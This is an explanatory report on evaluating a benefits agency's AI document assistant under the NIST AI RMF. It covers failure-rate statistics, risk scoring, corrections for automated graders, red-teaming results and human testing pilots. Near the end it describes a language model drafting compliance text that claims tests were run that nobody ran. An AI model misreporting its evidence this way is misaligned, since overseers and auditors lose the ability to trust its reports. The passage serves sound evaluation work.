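The result does not meet the agency's limit, which requires the upper end to be below 2%, but it is still the baseline for judging later improvements. At 50,000 applications a year, a 2.0% failure rate means about 1,000 false reports. If caseworkers catch 80% of them, about 200 needless letters go out each year. The caseworkers' check belongs in the baseline because it is already part of the process.

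Sampling error in the failure rate alone gives a range of roughly 130 to 307 letters. This range is based on an exact 80%, although that figure may be the least reliable in the calculation.

| Share that caseworkers catch | Letters a year at 1.3% | Letters a year at 2.0% | Letters a year at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 260 | 400 | 614 |
| 80% | 130 | 200 | 307 |
| 90% | 65 | 100 | 153 |

The structured experiment, in which caseworkers receive lists with known errors, would also measure the catch rate. If they caught 80 of 100 errors, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 71% to 87%. Combining both sources of sampling error with a standard approximation widens the range to roughly 110 to 360 letters. To narrow it, the agency would have to enlarge both samples, because testing another 10,000 applications would do little to reduce the uncertainty in the catch rate.

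The interval around a test result does not account for differences between the test and real work. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. Caseworkers who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than they would with 60 files waiting. To test them under normal conditions, the agency could hide the known errors among ordinary work, provided someone removes any the caseworkers miss before a letter goes out.

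The intervals also depend on how the agency chose the cases. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns that treating related documents as independent can materially understate the uncertainty. Drawing single applications at random avoids most of this problem. But if the agency had picked 200 local offices and taken five applications from each, one bad scanner could make all five from an office fail. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within offices, 1,000 applications would carry about as much information as 714 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 1.2% to 3.3%.

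### When a test finds no failures

The same 1,000 applications produce no case in which the assistant reveals another applicant's record. This is good news, but it can't show that the rate is zero. As with repeated attacks, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true rate. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

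upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 1,000 cases, the upper limit is about 0.3%. At 50,000 applications a year, that rate would mean about 150 disclosures, or roughly three a week. The test therefore cannot distinguish a safe assistant from one that leaks records that often.

Lonkar rearranges the formula to find how many failure-free cases a given limit requires, which is log(0.05) / log(1 − limit), rounded up.

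| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free cases needed | Failures a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 |

About 30,000 failure-free cases would support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If there were a single disclosure, the agency would need about 47,000 cases in total for the same limit. It also has to decide the sample size in advance, because the formula doesn't hold if testers keep going until the results look good.

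If two clerks each spent 15 minutes on every application, checking 30,000 applications would take 15,000 hours of work. The planted records make the test practical because a program can check the results. But 30,000 copies of a few invented files are not independent cases. If they all follow the same path through the search software, the whole test may miss a faulty access rule.

Testing several limits at once requires more cases. Five separate results, each with 95% confidence, don't give 95% confidence that all five are right. Lonkar suggests dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the five results. With 1% for each, testing the limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 cases with no failures.

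### Choosing the comparison

Two hundred needless letters a year could be an improvement or a new problem, depending on what would happen without the system. NIST says in *Framing Risk* that systems meant to augment or replace human work need some baseline for comparison, but that finding one is difficult because AI systems do different tasks from people and do tasks differently.

The natural comparison for the launch decision is the current human process. If the 3% error rate in the earlier audit came from 15 needless requests in 500 applications, the human process sends about 1,500 needless letters a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 900 to 2,450. The assistant's 200 a year looks much better, and the two intervals don't overlap.

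But the agency has to compare both processes at the same point. The caseworkers' 3% is the error rate in letters that went out, while the assistant's 2.0% is its error rate before anyone checked its work. The estimate of 200 letters also leaves out mistakes that caseworkers would add, so a trial with the assistant in use would be a fairer test. The errors may also affect different people. Caseworkers' mistakes might be scattered across all applicants, while the assistant's are concentrated among those with foreign documents.

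For an update, the agency should compare the new version with the previous one on the same applications. If the old version fails on 30 of 1,000 applications and the new one on 20, with 14 failures in common, the update has fixed 16 failures and introduced six. The failure rate falls by one percentage point, with a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.9 points. If the agency treated the results as two separate samples, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, and the agency couldn't rule out that the update had raised the failure rate. Lonkar recommends paired comparisons for this reason.

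The third comparison is with no AI system at all. In a comment on the second draft of the AI RMF, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for more guidance on whether to build or deploy AI systems, including how to consider alternatives without AI. The agency could use an online form that doesn't accept an application until the applicant has attached a file under each heading. The form couldn't detect an illegible payslip, but it also couldn't reveal a stranger's medical record. If it prevented most cases of missing documents, the assistant would add much less benefit.

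### The Defense Department's scoring matrix

The agency now has rates for two failures that differ greatly in severity. The US Department of Defense (DoD) has a simple way to put such risks on a common scale. DoD's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* is voluntary and aligned with the AI RMF. Assessors rate the consequence of each risk as minor, modest, major or extreme, after deciding what those words mean for their system. They also choose one of four bands for its probability:

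- Very unlikely: about 0–20%
- Unlikely: about 21–50%
- Likely: about 51–80%
- Very likely: about 81–100%

A matrix then supplies the score. In DoD's example, a likely risk with an extreme consequence scores 12, and a mitigation that makes it very unlikely lowers the score to 4. Both numbers fit a product of ranks from 1 to 4:

score = probability rank × consequence rank

The table gives this product for the agency's figures. A needless letter is rated modest (rank 2) and a disclosure extreme (rank 4), and the assumed disclosure rate is exactly the limit of 1 in 10,000.

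| Event | Probability | Band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false report in one application | 2% | Very unlikely | 2 |
| At least one false report in a year | Almost 100% | Very likely | 8 |
| A disclosure in one application | 0.01% | Very unlikely | 4 |
| At least one disclosure in a year | 99% | Very likely | 16 |

DoD lets stakeholders set acceptable thresholds, and one of its examples requires every risk to score below 6. Both failures meet that threshold if the agency counts them per application, but not if it counts them per year, even though the assistant is the same. An agency that uses DAGR should therefore define the event and the period before it scores anything. The bands are also so broad that a mitigation that cut false reports from 15% of applications to 0.1% would leave the score per application unchanged.

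The next step is to add up the scores within six groups of factors, which DoD calls STOPES: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. For example, three technological risks with scores of 1, 3 and 3 total 7. The total depends partly on how assessors divide the risks. "Misread documents" could be one risk with a score of 3, or three risks (photographs, foreign documents and handwriting) with a combined score of 9.

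DAGR also covers AI systems that depend on each other:

dependency sum = the system's own sum + strength of the dependency × the other system's sum

The agency's assistant depends on the classifier that sorts uploaded images. If the classifier has a technological sum of 6 after mitigation and the dependency's strength is 50%, it adds 3 to the assistant's total. It is sensible to count the dependency, since a misfiled image can cause a false report. But the guide has no procedure for measuring the 50%, so the extra precision is mostly illusory. McGregor and colleagues write that in risk scoring generally, assessors base likelihoods on evidence, judgement and experience, not on a statistical function.

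DAGR is more useful for starting a discussion than for measuring a baseline. It prompts users to consider matters that no scanner tests, such as funding and changes in the law, and DoD says that its questions are not meant as go/no-go criteria. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) described DAGR's supporting tools as still in development and listed more pilots of the surrounding toolkit as future work. The examples in the DAGR guide are illustrative, and neither the guide nor the paper reports results from scoring a real system.

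### Separating failure from harm

A false report that a caseworker catches does no harm to the applicant. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put this distinction into a formula for the expected loss per decision:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability of a failure. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. Srivastava and Sah call the model Bayesian and suggest updating the probability of harm as incident data accumulate. They propose the model as a metric for the Measure function of the AI RMF.

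The agency already knows the failure rate (0.02) and the share of errors that caseworkers miss (0.20). If a needless letter costs $40 in staff time and delay, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.20 × $40, or $0.16 per application. Over 50,000 applications a year, that is $8,000. Halving either rate would save $4,000 a year, so the agency can compare the cost of a better image reader with the cost of giving caseworkers more time.

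The same formula gives a much less certain estimate for disclosures. A disclosure does harm as soon as the wrong caseworker reads it, so P(H | F, A) is 1. At $10,000 per disclosure, the expected annual cost is $0 at the observed rate of zero and $1.5 million at the upper limit of 0.3%. The agency knows the smaller risk fairly well but knows very little about the risk from disclosures, which could be larger, so additional testing money would probably be better spent on disclosures.

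The separation depends on two assumptions: that harm occurs only when a failure gets through, and that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the second may be false, for example if organisations test highly automated systems more rigorously.

The factors can also affect each other. If errors become rarer, caseworkers may stop looking for them. If the assistant's failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5% but the share of errors that caseworkers catch falls from 80% to 40%, the number of needless letters drops only from 200 to 150. An evaluator who updated the failure rate but left the catch rate at 80% would predict 50.

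Srivastava and Sah illustrate the model with an invented credit system that handles 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each harmful failure costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures get through, for an expected monthly loss of $1,275,000. Human review lowers the share to 15% and the loss to $225,000. If the review costs $100,000, the net saving is $950,000 a month. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the saving depends on the 15% figure, which is an assumption.

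Srivastava and Sah's one real case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure led to harm, then solve for P(F) and get 0.98. This is an unsound estimate of a failure rate, because a single loss can't show how often releases failed, and dividing an actual loss by an assumed maximum doesn't produce a probability. The case shows how to label the parts of an incident, but it doesn't test the model's predictions. Srivastava and Sah leave that to future work and want a database of more than 500 incidents for it.

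### R-BED and the weight of consequences

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, published in November, builds on that formula and removes some of its assumptions. R-BED stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design. Its formula for losses from failures is:

E[L | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

The letter A now stands for the whole configured system, including its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. All three factors can change with the configuration, so the failure rate no longer has to be independent of automation. Srivastava treats two other routes to harm separately:

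- **Intended behaviour:** P(N | A) × E[S | N, A], where N is harm from a system that works as specified. The assistant might correctly report a missing birth certificate that a refugee has no way of obtaining.
- **Misuse:** P(attempt) × P(success | attempt, controls) × E[S | success]. A red-team scan can help estimate only the middle factor.

R-BED also includes the comparison in the calculation, defining incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss in a stated alternative. At $40 a letter, needless requests cost $60,000 a year with the human process and $8,000 with the assistant, so the incremental loss is −$52,000. Srivastava notes that attributing the difference to the system requires a suitable study design. Under R-BED's rules, harms without a measured quantity remain in separate categories, so the agency shouldn't subtract a price for lost privacy from the $52,000 saving.

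The amount of evidence R-BED requires depends on severity. A consequence counts as high if it is severe or irreversible, even when a safeguard makes it unlikely. Like the agency, R-BED requires the upper confidence bound to be within a limit set before testing. Both of the agency's claims are unresolved under this rule. The upper bound for false reports is 3.1%, above the 2% limit, and the upper bound for disclosures is 0.3%, above the 0.01% limit.

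Because a disclosure is irreversible, R-BED doesn't permit full deployment while that claim is unresolved. It would permit a restricted pilot only with a tested control outside the model that prevents disclosures. Limiting the pilot to 5% of applications would expose fewer people but wouldn't prevent a leak, so it wouldn't be enough by itself.

R-BED also corrects two common mistakes in risk calculations. The first is assuming that safeguards fail independently. If caseworkers miss 20% of false reports and a new filter misses 10%, multiplying the two suggests that only 2% get past both. But both may miss the same false reports, such as those involving blurred payslips, so as many as 10% could get past. Out of 1,000 false reports, up to 100 could then reach applicants instead of 20.

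The second is relying on averages alone. For each high-consequence harm, Srivastava asks for a stress scenario, which describes a severe but plausible event and needs no probability. The agency might work out what would happen if its access rules failed for a whole day and 200 applications went through. An expected loss of a few thousand dollars a year doesn't show whether the agency could cope with such a day.

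R-BED makes better use of the agency's evidence than the other two methods, mainly because an inconclusive test can't be counted as a good one. It also takes more work, and nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions. Srivastava's only worked example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds, and he lists seven hypotheses that still need testing.

### The dispute over a single risk score

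Managers often want a single risk score for each AI system. An agency with 40 systems and two auditors, for example, needs some way to decide where to begin. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues that without a score, overseers can't tell whether a chatbot's false statements are more dangerous than a recommendation system's declining accuracy. Its method draws on more than 1,200 recorded incidents and combines likelihood and impact, with adjustments for factors such as governance and the setting of use. The resulting score is meant for risk registers and audits.

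The main objection is that good results in one area can hide a dangerous failure in another. Lonkar proves that this can happen with any weighted average, so adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem. For example, if privacy has a weight of 20%, a system that scores zero on privacy and 100 on everything else gets a total of 80. It ranks above a system that scores 75 on everything, including privacy.

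The weights also introduce a choice that readers of the score may not notice. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) makes this choice visible by letting users adjust it. The dashboard combines a model's safety score s with its capability c, on the view that a more capable model could do more damage:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

If one model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, and another has 70 and 20, the first leads by 90 to 70 when w is 0. Raising w to 0.5 puts the second ahead by about 75 to 60, even though the test results are the same.

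Scores can also rest on unexplained components. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one provider's hazard score, which runs from 1 to 64, because the provider multiplies ratings for likelihood, severity and observability without making clear how it arrives at them.

Lonkar responds to the dispute by keeping the score but limiting its use. For each critical failure, a system must first pass a separate test showing that the upper bound on the failure rate is within its limit. A score can then rank the systems that pass. This answers the objection about hidden failures but not the one about arbitrary weights, so Lonkar also recommends publishing the weights beforehand and checking whether plausible alternatives change the ranking. His paper is theoretical and reports no trial of the method.

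NIST researchers have tried a different compromise, called "measurement trees", on working applications. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes these trees, which keep each summary score linked to the results it summarises. The evaluator chooses how to summarise each branch, and the choice can change the score. For example, a branch with results of 1 and 3 and a branch with results of 2 and 2 both average 2, but their maximums are 3 and 2. A reader can see which method the evaluator used and trace the score back to the data.

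NIST (2025) used such trees in a pilot evaluation of AI applications, scoring risks to validity and reliability on a scale up to 10. A meal planner scored 6.30 overall, which matches the worst of its three test results: 6.30 with fixed prompts, 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in trials with ordinary users. An average would have been about 4.2. NIST warns against comparing this score with those of the other applications, which had different tasks. The trees also do not handle uncertainty well, so Greenberg and colleagues consider them better suited to describing systems than to comparing systems directly.

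A tree for the benefits agency could have false reports on one branch and disclosures on another, each with its count, interval and limit. The agency could add a total to help auditors choose among 40 systems, but it shouldn't use that total to approve the assistant until both limits are met.

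## Reducing the manual work of validation

The benefits agency's clerks would need 850 hours to label the first test set by hand, and another 100 hours for each new set. The agency must also investigate failures and update documents for each new version of the assistant. Validation consists of six tasks, and tools help much more with some than others.

| Task | What a tool can do | What people still have to do |
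|---|---|---|
| Writing test cases | Draft scenarios, produce variations, create invented files | Check that cases are realistic and the answers right |
| Running tests | Nearly all of it | Set up the system and look into errors |
| Grading | Compare fixed answers with a key, or judge free text with some errors | Label a sample and review flagged answers |
| Investigating failures | Group similar failures and rerun them with one thing changed | Confirm the cause and choose a remedy |
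| Compiling evidence | Fill in versions, counts and dates, and draft text | Check each claim against a test |
| Deciding | Compare a result with a threshold | Set the threshold and accept the remaining risk |

Automated tools clearly save time on running tests, since sending 5,000 requests by hand would be impractical. Few published studies appear to measure the hours saved on the other tasks. A vendor's figure for hours saved means little unless the vendor also states how long the work took before and whether the new total includes time spent checking the tool's output.

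### Writing cases and investigating failures

A program can write test cases by filling in a template, or a language model can write them from a description, as in Choong and colleagues' 107 scenarios. The answer key is most reliable when the program sets the answer before generating the case. For example, it can specify that an invented applicant has sent a lease and a birth certificate but no payslip, then generate images of those two documents, so no clerk has to label the file. If a language model writes the application and the answer key together, it can make the same mistake in both, such as requiring a document that the agency abolished last year.

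If a clerk needs 30 minutes to write a test case and five minutes to check a generated one, 200 cases take 100 hours by hand and about 17 hours with the tool. If clerks reject half of the generated cases, they have to check 400, which takes about 33 hours and still saves 67. However, 200 cases generated from ten templates test only about ten situations.

Tools can also speed up the investigation of failures. A language model might read the records of 20 false reports and find that 12 involve combined photographs. These may not be the cause, because combined photographs may be common in successful cases too. To test whether they are, a program can split the 12 photographs, run the applications again and count how many false reports disappear.

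### Correcting an automated grader

The assistant's lists have fixed answers, so a simple program can score them against a key. Making the key takes the most work. For new applications, the agency could instead use an automated grader. This is a language model that receives the scans, the list of required documents and the assistant's answer, and checks whether the answer contains a false report.

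Human reviewers found 20 false reports in 1,000 applications, which gives the agency a baseline failure rate of 2.0%. Suppose the agency gives the same 1,000 cases to a grader that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers.

| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good answer | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

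The grader reports a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, although it matches the reviewers' judgments in 949 of 1,000 cases. A grader that passed every case would catch no failures but would match the reviewers in 980. Overall agreement is a poor way to judge a grader when failures are rare, so the agency needs to know the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

With those two rates, it can correct the result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the fact that flagged cases are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

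flag rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the agency, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the rate the reviewers found. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the grader does better than random guessing, meaning that its catch rate is higher than its false-alarm rate. If the two rates are close, the correction becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). For a grader that caught 60% of failures and wrongly flagged 40% of good answers, the denominator would be 0.2, which multiplies any error in the numerator by five.

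The agency has to estimate both rates from a check set, a sample of answers that people and the grader judge separately. Small errors in these estimates have a large effect on the corrected failure rate. It would be 3.1% if the estimated false-alarm rate were 4%, but 0.8% if the estimate were 6%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With a flag rate p, a true failure rate θ, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, it is:

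variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × c(1 − c)/m₁] / (c − f)²

Here n is the number of graded cases, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and failed answers in the check set. With 200 good answers and 100 failures, the agency's 95% interval runs from zero to about 6%. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten answers of each type, then using a rule to divide the rest of the check set between good and failed answers. For the agency, the rule gives about ten good answers for every failure.

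Lee and colleagues also ask whether people should label a check set or count failures directly. Which method needs fewer human labels depends on the failure rate. At a 2% failure rate, using the agency's grader would take more than three times as many labels as a direct count to reach the same precision, even with unlimited graded cases. The grader would save labels only at failure rates above about 8%. To save labels at 2%, a grader would have to be right about 98% of the time on both good and failed answers.

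The closest evidence to a direct measurement of labour saved is mixed. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none beat human-only labelling. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest, and newer models may have succeeded since. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for graders, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to reduce the number of human labels needed.

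### Using the grader as a filter

The agency can get more from the same grader by using it to select which cases people review. Reviewers check all 67 flagged cases and find 18 real failures. They then check a random sample of the other 933 cases, which contain two more failures. The table assumes that each case takes 15 minutes to review and that the sample contains neither of those two failures.

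| Cases that people review | Hours | Failures in the 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 250 | 20 |
| 67 flagged cases | 17 | At least 18 |
| 67 flagged, 200 others | 67 | 18 to 30, with 95% confidence |
| 67 flagged, 370 others | 109 | 18 to 23, with 95% confidence |

Reviewing 437 cases instead of 1,000 cuts review time by 56% and leaves the count only slightly uncertain. Skipping the random sample would save much more time, but the agency would have no evidence about what the grader missed. Even a sample of 200 has about a 62% chance of missing both hidden failures.

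Reviewers shouldn't know which cases the grader flagged, because they might look harder for faults in those cases. Mixing the 67 with the 370 in random order prevents this. Under Measure 2.13, the agency allows a grader to miss at most 5% of failures. This one misses 10%, so it doesn't qualify to replace the reviewers, but it can still sort cases for them.

### How graders go wrong

Recent studies have found that automated graders both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), probably the study closest to the agency's subject, tested answers to questions about statutes. The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, rejected 10.8% that people considered correct, and accepted 0.9% that people rejected. GPT-4o's accuracy would therefore be 62% according to the grader and 72% according to people. The grader sometimes rejected answers that were accurate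 but not specific enough.

Other graders are too lenient. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 14 to one under one set of instructions and 20 to one under another. Adding worked examples reduced the ratio to about five to one. One grader's safety filter also blocked it from judging many of the bad answers, which left gaps in the most important results.

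A grader's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit material such as violence. Different graders often disagreed about the same answer. Public benefits are also a regulated field, so a grader's good record on violent content is weak evidence that it can check the agency's answers.

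Hostile tests are even harder to grade automatically. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with 6,442 human-verified samples from attacks on language models and found that the graders did only slightly better than chance on average and greatly overstated how often attacks succeeded. The overstatement was worst for attacks such as Best-of-N, which make many attempts and count any success. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and its errors are independent, it has a 99% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 failed attempts. This is another reason for reviewers to read every attack that a scanner reports as successful.

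The correction formula can handle graders that are too strict or too lenient, but it assumes that their error rates are the same in the check set and in the test. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. It compared an older grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with human labels on 855 pairs of answers, each with one answer from an AI agent without memory and one from an agent with memory of earlier tasks. The grader wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe answers without memory and 16.5% of those with memory. An evaluator who used the error rates from the answers without memory to correct the results for those with memory would estimate that 32% of the latter were unsafe, compared with 21% according to the human labels.

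Researchers often have to assume, without testing it, that a grader's error rates on a check set also hold for other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to judge how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. On the check set, the grader caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. The researchers used these error rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. However, the check set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so they had to assume that the error rates also held for those pairs, which they described as plausible but untested.

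*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that an evaluator can reuse a check set for several models if the grader makes errors at the same rate on each of them. The agency can't assume this, because a new version of the assistant that writes longer explanations might lead the grader to make more errors. People should therefore label a new sample after each major update to the assistant and after any change to the grader or its instructions.

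### What ARIA's human testers found

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme gives people much of the work that automated tools take over elsewhere. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on its pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

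- **TV Spoilers:** the application has to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting private information.
- **Meal Planner:** it has to respect dietary needs, as a substitute for avoiding personalisation risks such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder:** it has to give accurate travel advice, as a substitute for avoiding confident falsehoods.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used fixed prompts. For example, the Meal Planner received eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs, with conditions such as a nut allergy and a $50 budget. Red-teamers tried to make each application break its rules. Field testers asked their own questions until they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* requires approval from the agency's research protections office before people take part.

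Seven annotators then assessed 508 dialogues, one from each session between a tester and an application, and made 1,582 annotations. NIST counted a violation if an application released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so an application could not score well by refusing everything. In 111 of 741 initial judgements (15%) on whether an application had broken a rule, the annotators chose "unable to determine". A grader that can answer only "yes" or "no" would hide this uncertainty.

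NIST combined the results using measurement trees, which Greenberg and colleagues describe. Each tree starts with scores for individual questions, such as whether an annotator saw a risk. The published figures are consistent with taking the average of the annotators' scores and the median of the users' scores, then averaging the two results at each level that has both. The overall score is the worst of the three levels' scores.

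On NIST's scale, where 10 is the highest risk, the Pathfinder application scored 0.72 with fixed prompts, 2.88 in red-teaming and 2.36 in field tests. The TV Spoilers application scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29. Both applications looked safest with fixed prompts. TV Spoilers scored worse in field tests than in red-teaming only because NIST used the median of the users' scores. The average would have been about 3.46, slightly below the red-team score. The Meal Planner did worst on the fixed prompts, so human testers don't always find more problems.

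These results suggest that fixed prompts miss questions nobody thought to write and problems that appear only in longer conversations. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki says that red-teaming and field testing can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time". But the evidence is thin, because the published scores cover one application per scenario, with three to eight fixed prompts each. A larger automated test might have found some of the same problems. Human annotators also scored all three levels, so the pilot didn't compare human grading with automated grading.

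Users and annotators also disagreed. In the Pathfinder field tests, the risk score was 1.67 based on users' questionnaires and 3.06 based on annotators' judgements. Users may not have noticed false travel information, just as a caseworker may not notice a false report. For TV Spoilers, the users' median of 5.00 was worse than the annotators' 3.58, but the users' average of 3.33 was slightly better. The benefits agency would therefore learn more by collecting both kinds of judgement than by only asking caseworkers whether the assistant works well.

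A pilot on this scale is too much work to repeat for every update. The agency could run one before launch and turn each new failure into an automated test. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation. Singapore has tried another way of sharing the work, in a pilot launched in February 2025 that paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*).

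### Measuring how much a system helps people

Testing the software alone cannot show what researchers call "uplift", the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and without it. In November 2026, CAISSI released a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and NIST is accepting comments on it until 22 February 2027.

Suppose the assistant finds 95% of missing documents by itself. Caseworkers find 92% without it and 96% with it, so the uplift is four percentage points. If caseworkers stopped looking for anything the assistant hadn't listed, they might find only 90%, and the uplift would be minus two points. The assistant's benchmark score would be 95% in both cases.

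To measure uplift, the agency could randomly assign 60 caseworkers to work with or without the assistant. Random assignment matters because volunteers may be more skilled or more enthusiastic about AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn from fields including medicine, economics and psychology. Software can assign the caseworkers, time their work and score the results. But even if each caseworker checks 50 files, for 3,000 checks in total, the sample size is still 60.

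The same method applies to dangerous uses of a model, such as getting help with laboratory procedures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) explains that researchers have to observe participants directly to collect data and keep them safe. Ethics review, experiments and analysis could take weeks to months. Its researchers expect most such studies to use college students, who may differ from the people of greatest concern. The agency has an easier job because its caseworkers are the actual users and their mistakes on copied files harm nobody.

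### Drafting compliance evidence

Language models are good at writing the documents that accompany a test. In 2026, NIST released a draft quick-start guide, SP 1353, with prompts for preparing documents under its Cybersecurity Framework, which is separate from the AI RMF. According to ComplexDiscovery, the draft advertises "compressing the initial drafting from weeks to hours". NIST's own figure is not a measured result for an agency's complete workload. Generative AI wrote the guide's sample records, which are for a fictional bank.

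One sample prompt tells a model to assess every outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework and label the organisation's practices "Strength", "Partial" or "Gap" wherever staff interviews indicate which applies. This could be a sensible way to prepare a first draft, but interviews show what staff believe about their controls, so a "Strength" label based on them is not evidence that the control works.

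The US military wants to automate more of the process. In April 2025, the Air Force asked small companies for software to automate the Risk Management Framework under SP 800-37, which is the older cybersecurity process, not the AI RMF. According to the call, reproduced in HigherGov's *AI/ML-Enhanced Risk Management Framework*, the current reliance on manual work leads to delays, inconsistencies and possible oversights. In June, CSIAC's *What artificial intelligence tools support the Risk Management Framework process?* (2025) asked for tools that could answer questions about security controls, keep documents up to date and collect supporting files.

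The Air Force's call includes a useful test of the software. A prototype must evaluate a product that went through the manual process within the previous two years, so assessors can compare the two results. A later version must evaluate a product that hasn't been through the process. But the call doesn't specify how closely the results must agree, and success with one product wouldn't show how often the tool misses a serious weakness. A better trial would use several products, include some with known faults, and withhold the earlier assessments from the tool. The Air Force should also count the hours experts spend correcting the drafts.

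The main danger is a well-written document that describes tests nobody ran. Suppose the benefits agency's security policy requires staff to test the assistant every quarter against instructions hidden in uploaded files. A language model reads the policy and writes, under Measure 2.7, "The agency tests the assistant every quarter against hidden instructions." This sounds like evidence of testing, but the model based it only on the policy's requirement, and staff may never have run the test.

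Careful formatting can make problems in an assessment harder to notice. An auditor might question a blank entry but accept a fluent paragraph that uses the right terms.

The agency can reduce this danger by separating results from descriptions. A program should copy every count, date and version number from the saved test logs, and each claim about the assistant's behaviour should link to the test run that supports it. If the file lists five successful attacks in 1,000 attempts, a program can check that the run exists, that the count matches and that the tested version is the one in use. If there is no run, the entry should be marked "not tested".

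These checks can't show whether a test was relevant, so someone who knows the agency's work has to compare each claim with its evidence. The official who approves the assistant should also open a few of the links before signing.

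## Reducing risks and monitoring the deployed system

The benefits agency's two main findings are that its assistant would cause an estimated 200 needless letters a year and could disclose up to about 150 applicants' records a year, although no disclosure occurred in the test. The Manage function of the AI RMF covers how the agency responds to these findings. NIST calls for an organisation to rank its risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available (Manage 1.2), plan a response to each important one (Manage 1.3), document the risks that remain (Manage 1.4) and decide whether to go ahead with the system (Manage 1.1).

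Disclosures rank first because nobody can undo them and the agency can't yet rule out a high rate. False reports come second, but the agency may well fix them sooner, since trying new instructions for the assistant takes almost no effort.

### Mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept

NIST lists four possible responses to a risk. The agency uses all of them.

| Risk | Response | What the agency does | What remains |
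|---|---|---|---|
| Another applicant's record appears in a list | Mitigate | Lets the assistant open only the file it is checking | Pages that someone put in the wrong file |
| A false report leads to a needless letter | Mitigate | Makes the assistant cite the page it relied on | About 100 letters a year, if the retest holds up |
| The supplier leaks data | Transfer | Makes the supplier pay for notices and legal work | The applicant's loss of privacy |
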